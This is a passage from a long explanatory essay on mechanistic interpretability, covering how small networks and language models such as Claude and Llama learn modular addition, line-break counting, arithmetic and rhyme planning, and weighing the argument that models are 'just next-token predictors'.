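By the time the network generalised, its training loss had long been close to zero, so fitting the training pairs better can't have been the main reason for the change. Nanda and colleagues attribute it to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Memorising takes more weight for every extra pair, whereas the circles handle all pairs with the same weights. Once both methods get the training pairs right, weight decay pushes the network towards the one that needs less total weight. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, their networks never grokked. With enough training data there was no delay,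 and the loss fell on seen and unseen pairs together.

The researchers also tracked the change during training. At each stage they removed the five frequencies from the network's scores and measured how much worse it did on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes the removal made little difference, so the network was memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 the removal hurt performance more and more, although accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay was removing the memorised answers that had been masking the effect of the circles. As with the parity networks of Barak and colleagues, the network made steady progress while its accuracy curve stayed flat. But the researchers had to know the finished algorithm before they could measure this progress, and they couldn't predict when the jump would come.

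The explanation based on efficiency has since passed a harder test. If memorising becomes less efficient with each added pair and the method using circles does not, then memorising should be more efficient only below some critical amount of data. A network that has already generalised should therefore go back to memorising if training continues on too few pairs, and a network trained on close to the critical amount should generalise only partly. Vikrant Varma and colleagues predicted both effects and then observed them in 2023, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

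Weight decay explains why training favors the circles, but not how gradient descent finds them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, using a simpler network without attention and a modulus of 23. Each unit's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. The paper proves that when these weights are small, the frequency with the strongest start and the best alignment between the unit's input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the others, so each unit ends up with a single wave. The frequency a unit ends up with is random, but the waves appear consistently across runs.

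The same analysis shows how units that only add and apply a fixed function can multiply cosines. For their proofs, He and colleagues use units that square their total. The square of cos α + cos β contains the term 2 cos α cos β, which equals cos(α + β) + cos(α − β), so it includes the cosine of the sum along with some unwanted terms. When the network adds up the outputs of many units with the same frequency but evenly shifted waves, most of the unwanted terms cancel. In the example with modulus 7, such a network would give the highest score, 1.25, to the right answer, 0.375 to 1 and 3 (which are 4 + 4 and 5 + 5 modulo 7), and −0.5 to the rest, up to an overall scale.

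*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) includes a proof that networks built from square waves, which jump between two values instead of varying smoothly, also reach perfect accuracy on modular addition if they have enough units.

### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues described their network as "fully" reverse-engineered, but other researchers soon disputed how general the result was. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained one transformer with ordinary attention and another with attention fixed to weight both numbers equally. Both learned addition modulo 59 perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that only the first used the rotation method, which they called the Clock.

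The second network used an algorithm called the Pizza, which starts by averaging the two points. With modulus 7, 4 + 5 equals 2, and the point halfway between 4 and 5 lies in the direction of 4.5 steps. The other pairs that add up to 2 are 1 + 1, 0 + 2 and 3 + 6, with midpoints in the directions of 1, 1 and 4.5 steps. Since 1 and 4.5 are half a turn apart, all four midpoints are on one straight line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the nearest line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza. This requires absolute values, which are easy to compute with units that turn negative totals into zero, and it needs no attention.

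Unlike the Clock, the Pizza has difficulty with numbers that are almost opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. The midpoint of 3 and 6 is only 0.22 from the centre, compared with 0.90 for 4 and 5. On the circle with *k* = 2, however, 3 and 6 are close together and their midpoint is 0.90 from the centre, so using several circles can compensate for the weakness of each.

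Zhong and colleagues used this to predict the networks' mistakes. When they cut each network down to a single circle, the accuracy of the network with fixed attention fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, as predicted, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. As they gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched rather abruptly from Pizza to Clock, though all of these networks had perfect accuracy and couldn't be told apart by their answers.

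A good fit between formula and network isn't enough to tell the Clock from the Pizza either. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the Clock formula explains 81 per cent of the variance in artificial scores generated by the Pizza formula, and vice versa. Nanda and colleagues' formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in their network's scores, which is too high for a pure Pizza but could still fit a mixture of the two.

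Many networks fit neither description. The circular arrangement turns up in study after study, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a "robust empirical regularity". But when Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to perfect accuracy, only 34 per cent passed their strict test for circles. With two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. The team left the other solutions, in which the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, for later work.

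### Attempts to unify the answers

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a more abstract procedure. Their claim matters for large networks, because there is little hope of finding common patterns in them if one small task has several unrelated solutions. The paper compares the procedure with the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows when a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, a positive whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10.

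A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues propose that each frequency does something similar to dividing by a factor, but less exact, by narrowing the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle. Different circles put different numbers next to each other, so the overlap of a few groups leaves one candidate. They prove that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to score well above the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in their trained networks follow this curve. The exception is a network with a single hidden layer and no trainable encoding of the numbers, which learns about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, and they say they don't know why.

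A partly overlapping group, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), examined hundreds of trained networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, and also downloaded Zhong and colleagues' own Clock and Pizza models. In both, the totals entering the first layer of units after attention formed the same disc shape, which is what averaging two points on a circle produces. The group concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

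That conclusion is probably too strong. The measurements behind it come mostly from the first layer, and a network can start with something like a Pizza and still produce scores like those of a Clock. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained with a modulus of 31 under several learning rules, all had scores that hardly depended on the difference between the two numbers. Adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula improved the fit to these scores by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza scores. Some of the disagreement is therefore about which part of the network to look at and how abstractly to describe it. All sides agree that these networks add by combining waves of a few frequencies.

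Another reason for caution is that researchers who expect an attractive algorithm can find signs of it in a network that does something else. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) generalised the rotation method to other operations, including combining two reorderings of a list. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found a different procedure. McCracken and colleagues take this as a refutation of the earlier claim.

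### An adder that doesn't carry

Engineers commonly build logic circuits for binary addition but not for addition modulo a prime, so binary addition is a fairer test of the comparison between neural networks and circuits. In *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, the programmer Casey Primozic trained a network to add two eight-bit numbers, with 256 subtracted from any total of 256 or more. He had seen small networks use their units as logic gates, so he expected a chain of gates that passed the carry from column to column. He thought this might need at least eight layers.

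The network had three layers, with 12, 10 and 8 units, and 422 adjustable numbers in all. Primozic checked its accuracy on more than 32,000 pairs of numbers. He noticed that the first layer's weights roughly doubled from each binary digit to the next (0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1) and were nearly the same for both input numbers. Engineers use this arrangement in digital-to-analogue converters, which turn the bits of a sound file into a voltage for a loudspeaker. A single unit with such weights adds the two numbers by summing its weighted inputs.

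In binary, 5 + 6 is 101 + 110. Weighting the digits of each number by 4, 2 and 1 gives a total of 4 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 11, which must then be turned back into binary digits. When one counts upwards, the last digit alternates between 0 and 1, the next changes after every two numbers, the next after every four, and so on. Each digit is therefore a wave with its own period. A unit whose output follows −sin(2π(total + ½)/period) is positive when the digit should be 1 and negative when it should be 0.

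| Digit | Period | Wave at a total of 11 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eights | 16 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Fours | 8 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Twos | 4 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Ones | 2 | 1.00 | 1 |

The result is 1011, or 11 in decimal. This example simplifies what Primozic found. His network lacked some of the waves and combined others to replace them, and its later layers pushed values such as −0.38 towards −1 or 1. The long carries he had worried about cause no trouble, because 255 + 1 is 256, where every wave is back at the start of its period.

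No quantity in this scheme represents a carried 1, so a search of the network for the carry would find nothing, even though the network is not using a table.

The evidence is weaker than for modular addition. Primozic read the weights and plotted the units' outputs, but he reports no tests in which parts of the network were removed, and he repeatedly rounded weights during training. The first layer also used a function he designed, which resembles one period of a flattened sine wave, so waves were easy for the network to produce. With the more common unit, which turns negative totals into zero, the network might have learned a different algorithm.

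### Thousands of ANDs at once

A task made up entirely of logic gates is a harder case for the comparison. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network to output the AND of every pair of its 100 inputs, exactly three of which were 1 at any time. There are 4,950 pairs, but the network had only 1,000 units between input and output. An engineer with enough units would give each AND its own unit. This network had too few, so some units had to contribute to more than one AND.

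Theorists had already proposed a way to share it, in which each unit reads only a small random selection of the inputs, with a weight of 1 for those and 0 for the rest. This keeps irrelevant inputs from interfering. In the trained networks, every unit instead read every input with one of two weights, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the others, in no apparent order.

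For any two inputs, *x* and *y*, the units therefore fall into four groups, depending on the weight each input gets. Newgas calculates each group's output when all other inputs are 0 and each unit adds 0.05 to its total before replacing negative totals with zero.

| *x*, *y* | Both 0.1 | Only *x* 0.1 | Only *y* 0.1 | Both −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
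| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The next layer can compute AND by adding the first and last columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying the result by 4, which gives 0, 0, 0 and 1. None of the four groups computes AND by itself. Of 1,000 units, roughly 560 are in the first group, 190 in each of the middle two and 60 in the last. The third active input disturbs all of them, but the effect varies from unit to unit, so averaging over the groups removes most of the error. Other weightings of the columns give XOR or any other function of two bits. For a different pair of inputs, the same 1,000 units fall into four different groups.

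Newgas found that networks spread the computation in this way even when they had 4,950 units, enough to give each AND its own unit. He suggests that weight decay encourages this, because it penalizes many small weights less than a few large ones. By his approximate calculation, the dense solution also makes smaller errors than the theorists' sparse one when few inputs are on at once. With ten or more of the 100 inputs on, the networks began to switch to cruder solutions.

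It is debatable how much of this the network learned. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the second, the second layer used the units in a similar way. He accepts that the two-valued weights reduce the error only by a constant factor, so the network's accuracy may come largely from having many different units to combine. In either case, a search for the few connections that compute one particular AND would fail, and deleting a single unit would slightly disturb all 4,950 outputs. The removal test that worked well on the five frequencies depends on the network having separate parts.

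### Procedures that nobody specified

The networks in these experiments were trained only on questions and their answers, and gradient descent produced algorithms that use rotations, analogue sums and pools of shared units. These results directly support the premise that researchers have seen learned algorithms in trained networks. The binary adder's procedure surprised the person who had set the task.

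Addition of any kind has a compact procedure that a network under pressure to keep its weights small can learn, whereas the capitals of the world's countries follow no rule and a network can only store them. Researchers also chose tasks they already understood mathematically, since otherwise they would probably not have recognised trigonometry in a grid of decimal numbers. Nanda and colleagues write that even their one-layer network took a lot of manual work to analyse, and that larger models have more and larger circuits. Because the tasks were selected in this way, we can't use these cases to estimate how much of a large network consists of compact procedures.

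Logic gates are proof that networks of simple units can compute almost anything, but they are a poor guide to the algorithms that networks learn. The modular adders compute with waves, Primozic's adder has no carry, and the network that computes thousands of ANDs need not contain any unit that works as an AND gate.

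## What has been found inside language models

The networks in the previous section each learned one task. A language model learns from ordinary text and must handle sums, recipes, court rulings and computer code with the same weights, so it might contain nothing as orderly as the five circles of the modular adder. Researchers call the orderly structures they find in these models "circuits". The term comes from work on image networks and doesn't refer to Boolean circuits.

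### Circuits that aren't made of gates

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs. They use "feature" for something in the picture, such as a curve or a floppy ear, that a unit or a weighted combination of units responds to. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In one circuit, a car detector has positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of the area it covers and from wheel detectors in the lower part. In another, separate chains of units respond to dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. Each chain suppresses the other, and later units respond to heads facing either way.

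The wiring diagram of a Boolean circuit determines its output for every input. A circuit in InceptionV1 is part of a larger network, and researchers leave out many small weights whose role they don't understand. Its signals are graded, and a single unit can respond to several different things, such as cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relations between those meanings.

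Olah and colleagues offer seven kinds of evidence that certain units detect curves. In the most demanding test, they set new weights by hand, following their explanation, and checked that the handmade detectors behaved much like the learned ones. This is good evidence that training on natural data can produce parts that people can understand. But the network was trained on photographs rather than text, and they admit that they had only anecdotal evidence that the same circuits form in many different networks.

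### Copying from earlier in the text

The best-known circuit in language models is the induction head. If a story introduces a character called Orla Venn and later mentions "Orla", the next token is probably "Venn". A table of common word pairs can't predict this, because the writer invented the name.

A transformer can find it in two steps. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and this procedure needs heads in two different layers.

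1. A head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before. The position of "Venn" now carries the mark "preceded by Orla".
2. When the model reaches the second "Orla", a head in a later layer finds the position with that mark and raises the probability of the token there, which is "Venn".

The same few operations work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so the model has learned a small algorithm rather than a list of answers.

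Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, followed these heads through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). In transformers with at least two layers, the heads appeared quite suddenly, early in training, and left a visible bump in the loss curve. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Transformers with one layer, which can't chain two heads, showed no such sudden improvement. When the researchers altered the architecture so that one layer was enough, those models improved suddenly too. Removing the heads from small models removed most of the improvement. For large models, the only evidence was that the heads appeared at the same time as the improvement.

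The mark "preceded by Orla" doesn't help predict the token after "Venn", so it is a case of pre-caching, like the marks after each "A" in Rofin and colleagues' toy task.

### Counting characters to the end of the line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often limit lines to a fixed width. Line breaks are tokens, so a model trained on such documents has to predict them. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Anthropic first published the research in October 2025.

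In one example, lines hold up to 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the line has to break. If the text asks for element 50 instead, "tin" brings the line to 46 and fits. People can see at a glance whether a word fits, but the model receives only tokens, with no information about how many characters each one has.

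The researchers took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. For each character position from 1 to 150, the researchers then averaged the model's internal state over all tokens that ended at that position in a line. Six directions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation among these 150 averages, which lay in order along a twisting, helix-like curve in those six dimensions.

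A curve is a sensible compromise. A single quantity that grew with the count would need either an enormous range or tiny gaps between neighbouring counts. Giving every count its own direction would keep the counts apart but take up 150 dimensions.

The curve also lets the model compare the count with the width of the line. In a simplified version, both are angles, with 3 degrees per character. A count of 42 is at 126° and a width of 50 is at 150°. An attention head turns every count forward by 24° and then attends to the previous line break more strongly the closer the two angles are. Closeness here means the cosine of the difference:

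| Characters on the line | Angle after turning | Difference from 150° | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 84° | 66° | 0.41 |
| 30 | 114° | 36° | 0.81 |
| 42 | 150° | 0° | 1.00 |
| 50 | 174° | 24° | 0.91 |

For lines of 80 characters, the same head responds most strongly at 72. At any width, its response peaks when about eight characters are left. Multiplying the count and width as plain numbers couldn't produce this peak, because the product grows with both. In Claude, the similarity between counts and widths never exceeds about 0.25 before the rotation and comes close to 1 after it.

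A single attention head doesn't measure the number of characters left in a line precisely enough. Gurnee and colleagues found one whose output was about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model has several such heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the values. Near the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the likely next word vary along perpendicular directions, so a single weighted sum and a threshold can decide whether the word fits. On real text, this rule ranked a place with a line break above one without a break 91 per cent of the time.

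The removal tests are consistent with this account. Deleting the six directions raised the loss a lot only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count at the end of the "aluminum" example with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

The researchers also used the mechanism to cause a mistake. The heads that measure from the previous line break also attend to the string "@@", which in records of code changes can mark a different place to start counting. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the prediction of the break. Of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that did serious damage mostly came from code. Strings that drew more attention away from the real line break tended to do more damage. Such an error would be hard to guess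 from the training objective or the model's ordinary behaviour.

The count is an estimate. Heads in the first layer effectively multiply the number of tokens by about four characters each and correct for unusually long or short tokens, and the second layer refines the result. A count read from the model's state after the second layer is typically off by about five characters. Gurnee and colleagues leave some of the procedure unexplained, including how the model derives one width from several earlier lines and how it handles words made of several tokens.

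Astral Codex Ten uses the line-break case because the task is literally next-token prediction, yet the mechanism doesn't consist of statistics about which token tends to follow which. That description is fair for the line break, but the same prediction also depends on the name of element 13, which the model must have stored.

### The same count in other models

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found a closely related mechanism in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which suggests that the mechanism is not an accident of one model. They asked the model for sentences of a given length that end in a given word, such as ten words ending in "telescope". It almost always produced the exact length when asked for fewer than eleven words. Three attention heads in one layer read the requested length, and their combined output grows as the sentence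 approaches its end. When the researchers replaced the stored length with one from a request for a shorter sentence, the probability of the final word rose at the position where the shorter sentence would have ended.

The same heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. If a prompt contains two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will end after about the same number of characters. It stores the length at the closing mark of each string, and replacing these stored lengths with ones from shorter strings made it end the third string early. Stored lengths and current positions lie on matching curves, as in Claude. Dunefsky and colleagues then searched ordinary text for other places where these heads were active, and found tweets quoted in news articles and tables drawn with keyboard characters.

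Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found that a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, represents the character count as a helix. Deleting the three directions that contain the helix made the line breaks much worse, while deleting three random directions had almost no effect. But the helix is noisy, and the model's line breaks miss the target by 13.5 characters on average. The researchers trained the model to make the helix more regular, without scoring its predictions, and the average error fell to 7.3. Ordinary training on line breaks brought it down to 4.6.

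They then copied the regular helix from the trained model into the original one, which reduced the error only from 13.5 to 12.9. The helix is therefore necessary for good line breaks, but its irregularity isn't what limits the original model's performance. Training must also have changed something outside the three directions, since copying over other directions or later layers recovered much of the gain.

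### How language models add

Three accounts of addition appeared within months of each other, and they seem to disagree.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate narrows the sum to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5, so the model gets the right answer without carrying. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described adding the digits and carrying the 1, so a model's account of its own arithmetic is evidently poor evidence about the algorithm it learned.

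Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied three other models, each with several billion weights, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). The models represent a number as a position on each of several circles, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, along with a quantity that grows steadily with the number. Adding amounts to rotation around the circles, much as in the small networks trained on modular addition.

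In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied single units in language models doing arithmetic. Each important unit responded to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, and raised the probability of the answers that fit. No unit was reliable alone, but together they usually produced the right number. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor recall memorised sums.

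In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) suggest how these descriptions could fit together. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, rather than moving six steps around the circle on which it represents the months. When the researchers copied part of the internal state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Finding a geometric shape in a model's internal states therefore doesn't prove that the model calculates with it.

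The model's addition depends heavily on 28 units in one layer, about 0.2 per cent of that layer. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 per cent. Switching off all the other units in the layer left accuracy at 86 per cent. The same 28 units add numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

The units fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When the model adds hours, one unit in the period-5 group multiplies two signals. The first is strong if the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is strong if the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. Alone, this unit is a heuristic of the kind Nikankin and colleagues describe. But each unit in the group also contributes an arrow on a circle, and together the arrows add up to one that points to the remainder when the sum is divided by the group's period. For 18 + 4, the period-5 and period-10 groups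 both point to 2, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 or by 10.

The bag of heuristics and the trigonometry may therefore describe the same machinery, the first one unit at a time and the second as a group. The last-digit path in Claude also resembles a circle with period 10. This reading is plausible but not established. Feucht and colleagues studied one model closely and warn against assuming that others add in the same way. To change the model's answers by rotating the circles, they had to amplify the signal to ten times its normal strength, so these circles alone may not determine the answer.

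Llama's method also isn't as general as the carrying procedure. When Todd and colleagues asked the same model about months, it was always right if the sum was 12 or less, but its accuracy over sums up to 96 was 36.3 per cent. Some of the errors arise after the addition. For questions about months that the model got wrong, Feucht and colleagues could still recover the correct sum from its internal state in 63 per cent of their tests. Asked for the month twenty months after October, the model had apparently computed 30 but failed to convert it to June.

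### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to more or less improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme, as a model that produces one token at a time could do.

The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a different line that led up to "green". They repeated the insertion on 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70 per cent of the time.

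The changes to the middle of the line show that an early choice of "green" shaped the words leading up to it, which is a modest form of planning. If the feature had only raised the probability of "green" wherever it could occur, there would have been no reason for the earlier words to change.

This result doesn't show that models plan most of what they write, and it is compatible with the evidence against planning that Rofin and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. A rhyme restricts how a line can end before the line begins, as does a request for ten words, the last being "telescope", but most sentences have no such restriction.

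### Good predictions without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues found evidence that a network can predict its data well without having found the process behind the data. They trained a transformer on simulated planets orbiting their suns, and it learned to predict the planets' later positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. The forces the network output were badly wrong. A program that searched for a formula matching these forces returned nonsensical laws, with a different one for each sample of solar systems.

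A planet's orbit is almost an ellipse, and anyone who knows the ellipse and the planet's timing can predict its next position. Johannes Kepler did so decades before Newton published his law of gravitation. Training a network to predict positions therefore does little to make it calculate forces, which is again the weak step in the argument from data.

The result counts against the idea that learning to predict accurately is enough to learn the underlying laws. It is weaker evidence about whether the network runs an algorithm, because Vafa and colleagues measured what the network learned from further training and didn't read a procedure from its weights. The network could contain a good method for continuing ellipses, or many local rules that each cover some orbits.

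In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They reported that they could read the contents of the squares from its internal state. When they altered the stored contents of a square, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to suit the altered board, which showed that it was using the stored board to make its predictions.

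Vafa and colleagues also tested an Othello network and found that its internal representation of the board was fragile. The network tended not to distinguish between boards that allow the same next moves. Rofin and colleagues attribute this weakness to the lack of a direct training signal for squares that don't affect the next move. The gap between how well the network represents these squares and the others grows in the deeper layers.

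This probably explains much of the contrast between the two studies. An Othello disc that doesn't affect the next move may matter five moves later, so training still rewards keeping track of it. In the orbit data, the ellipse is enough to predict every later position. Networks seem to learn the parts of the process that improve some prediction, and to learn them less reliably the more indirect the benefit is.

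### What nobody has read

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still object that they cover almost nothing. Llama-3.1-8B has about 460,000 units of the kind that Feucht and colleagues examined, and only 28 of them are the adders. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from that quarter, and even those are explained only in part.

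Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying behaviours that a model performs consistently well, because those are more likely to have clear mechanisms. This is good advice for finding algorithms, but it further biases the sample towards them, as the choice of tasks did with the small networks.

People who suspect that the rest of a language model also contains programs reply by citing *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), in which Jonas and Kording experimented on a simulated MOS 6502, a video-game chip with about 3,500 transistors. They could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with the cells of a brain. They disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start.

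Some transistors were essential for only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but none of them specialises in that game. Each one helps to perform a simple operation, such as adding bits, that one game happened to need at that point and the others did not. A similar result in a brain might lead to a report of a "Donkey Kong cell". The patterns that the other methods found in the data were no more informative.

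The study shows that a network can be running a procedure even when its insides look like a mess. The line-break research is a similar case from a real language model. Gurnee and colleagues first tested for quantities they expected and failed to find the counting mechanism, though it was there. This was partly because they were looking for a mixture of the current position and the line width that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They made progress once they had an automatically generated list of features to start from.

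The reply doesn't show that the unread part of a language model contains algorithms, because failing to find an algorithm isn't evidence that there is one. Jonas and Kording knew that the chip ran programs because people had designed it to, but no one has such knowledge about the unread part of a language model. Their methods would presumably also have failed on a vast store of associations with no compact procedure in it. The unread weights may hold more procedures like the line counter, more stored facts like the name of element 13, or heuristics that have no shorter description, and a failed attempt to read them doesn't rule out any of these.

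## Whether naming the training rule describes the trained system

Researchers have worked out only a small part of what goes on inside any large language model. Engineers trained the model to predict the next token, but whether we can infer the rest from that depends on what "next-token predictor" means. People use the phrase in three ways.

### Output, training and mechanism

The phrase can describe the form of a model's output. As *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) explains, a single call to the model returns a probability for every word that might come next. This is true of ChatGPT and Claude, but it reveals little about how they work, because a program that only counts pairs of words has the same kind of output. People can also predict text. In an experiment Claude Shannon published in 1951, a reader guessed a text letter by letter and got 69 per cent of the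 letters right, presumably by understanding it.

The phrase can also describe the training rule, which raises the probability of the token that came next. Or it can describe the mechanism, meaning that the learned algorithm is something like a lookup of which tokens tend to follow which. A model may well complete "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" this way, but Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a different method to decide where to break a line, which involves counting characters.

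People who dismiss language models often start from undisputed facts about their output and training and end with a claim about their mechanism. The blog post *In defense of stochastic parrots* gives what it describes as an overly simplistic yet defensible story of how models work. In this story, a model guesses the missing word in "Four score and ___" and makes a note in a "statistical word ledger" after each wrong guess. Gradient descent does change some numbers after a poor guess, but the training rule doesn't require those numbers to work like a ledger, so the ledger is an added claim about the mechanism.

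Other critics make direct claims about the mechanism. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* quotes a 2023 paper in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that language models can't understand because of "their lack of generative world models". Researchers can test this claim by examining a network's internals, and their evidence from Othello networks is mixed.

### The missing premise

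Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, set out what is wrong with the inference they call the redescription fallacy. In full, the argument needs two premises:

1. Everything a language model does consists of next-token predictions (or statistical calculations, or linear algebra).
2. No system that consists of such operations can have the capacity in question, such as reasoning.
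3. Therefore, the language model doesn't have that capacity.

Critics tend to state the first premise and the conclusion but leave out the second premise. Millière and Buckner say the argument is valid only if critics also provide evidence for the second premise. A piano is a collection of hammers that strike strings, but it doesn't follow that a piano can't produce harmony. Likewise, few people conclude that brains can't think because they are collections of firing neurons.

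These comparisons show that the argument is incomplete, but its missing premise is sometimes true. "It's just one threshold unit" is a sound reason to conclude that something can't compute XOR, because four inequalities prove that no such unit can. Theorists also have good reason to think that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't follow arbitrarily long lists of swaps in one pass. In both cases, theorists derived the limit from a description of the system.

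Nobody has derived a comparable limit from "it predicts the next token", and a network that fits this description can still add by carrying digits. An engineer could set a network's weights by hand so that it adds this way and then gives the right answer a probability close to 1. That network would still be predicting the next token.

Millière and Buckner list six kinds of evidence about a language model: its architecture, training objective, size, training data, behaviour, and findings about its internal representations and computations. They think the first four are often not enough to settle what a model can do.

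### What reinforcement learning changes

The rule of predicting text fully describes the training of base models only. In The Argument, Kelsey Piper says that people coined "stochastic parrot" for such models, when further training for specific tasks was in its infancy. After training a model to predict text, engineers now train it further with reinforcement learning, which scores whole answers.

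Shanahan thinks further training on human ratings changes little. He imagines a controversial politician called Boris Frump and the prompt "Boris Frump is a". A base model might be equally likely to continue with high praise or a crude insult. If human raters favour neutral answers, further training might lead it to write "a well-known politician" instead. According to Shanahan, the user is now asking which words are most likely to come next among those raters would approve of, and the result is still a model of human text, but slightly skewed.

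The size of the skew depends on the training. A common method raises the expected reward but penalises the model for departing from the base model's probabilities. The ideal result is the base model's probability for each answer multiplied by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, with all the probabilities then rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose that praise and insult each start with a probability of 0.45 and the neutral answer with 0.10. The neutral answer earns a reward of 3 and the others earn 0. If β is 1, the neutral answer ends up with a probability of 0.69. If β is 0.2, its probability is above 0.9999, which is much more than a slight skew. Since Shanahan wrote in early 2023, companies have made much heavier use of reinforcement learning on problems where a program checks the answer, and the result of that check doesn't depend on whether a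 human would have written the answer.

Shanahan also suggests treating the further-trained model as a base model trained on a larger collection of text, with many examples written by raters. But for any system that produces text, including a person writing, one can imagine a collection whose statistics match its output, so the description doesn't distinguish predictors from other producers of text.

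In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the later training. They argue that language models are like Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner but became a toy when its makers adapted it for children by adding colours and moulds. Engineers similarly took language models and later optimised them for answering questions and giving advice. The paper contrasts this with WD-40, which many people use as a lubricant. There is little evidence that its makers changed the formula for that purpose, so it is still a product for displacing water.

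This is a reasonable account of what a chatbot is for, but it doesn't explain how the chatbot works. By the same argument, a base model with no further training would be a mere predictor, even if it contained the same machinery for addition as the chatbot.

### What the label leaves unexplained

In their second argument, Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one system trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. The first can say who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg. "It predicts the next token" is true of both systems, so it can't explain why their abilities differ.

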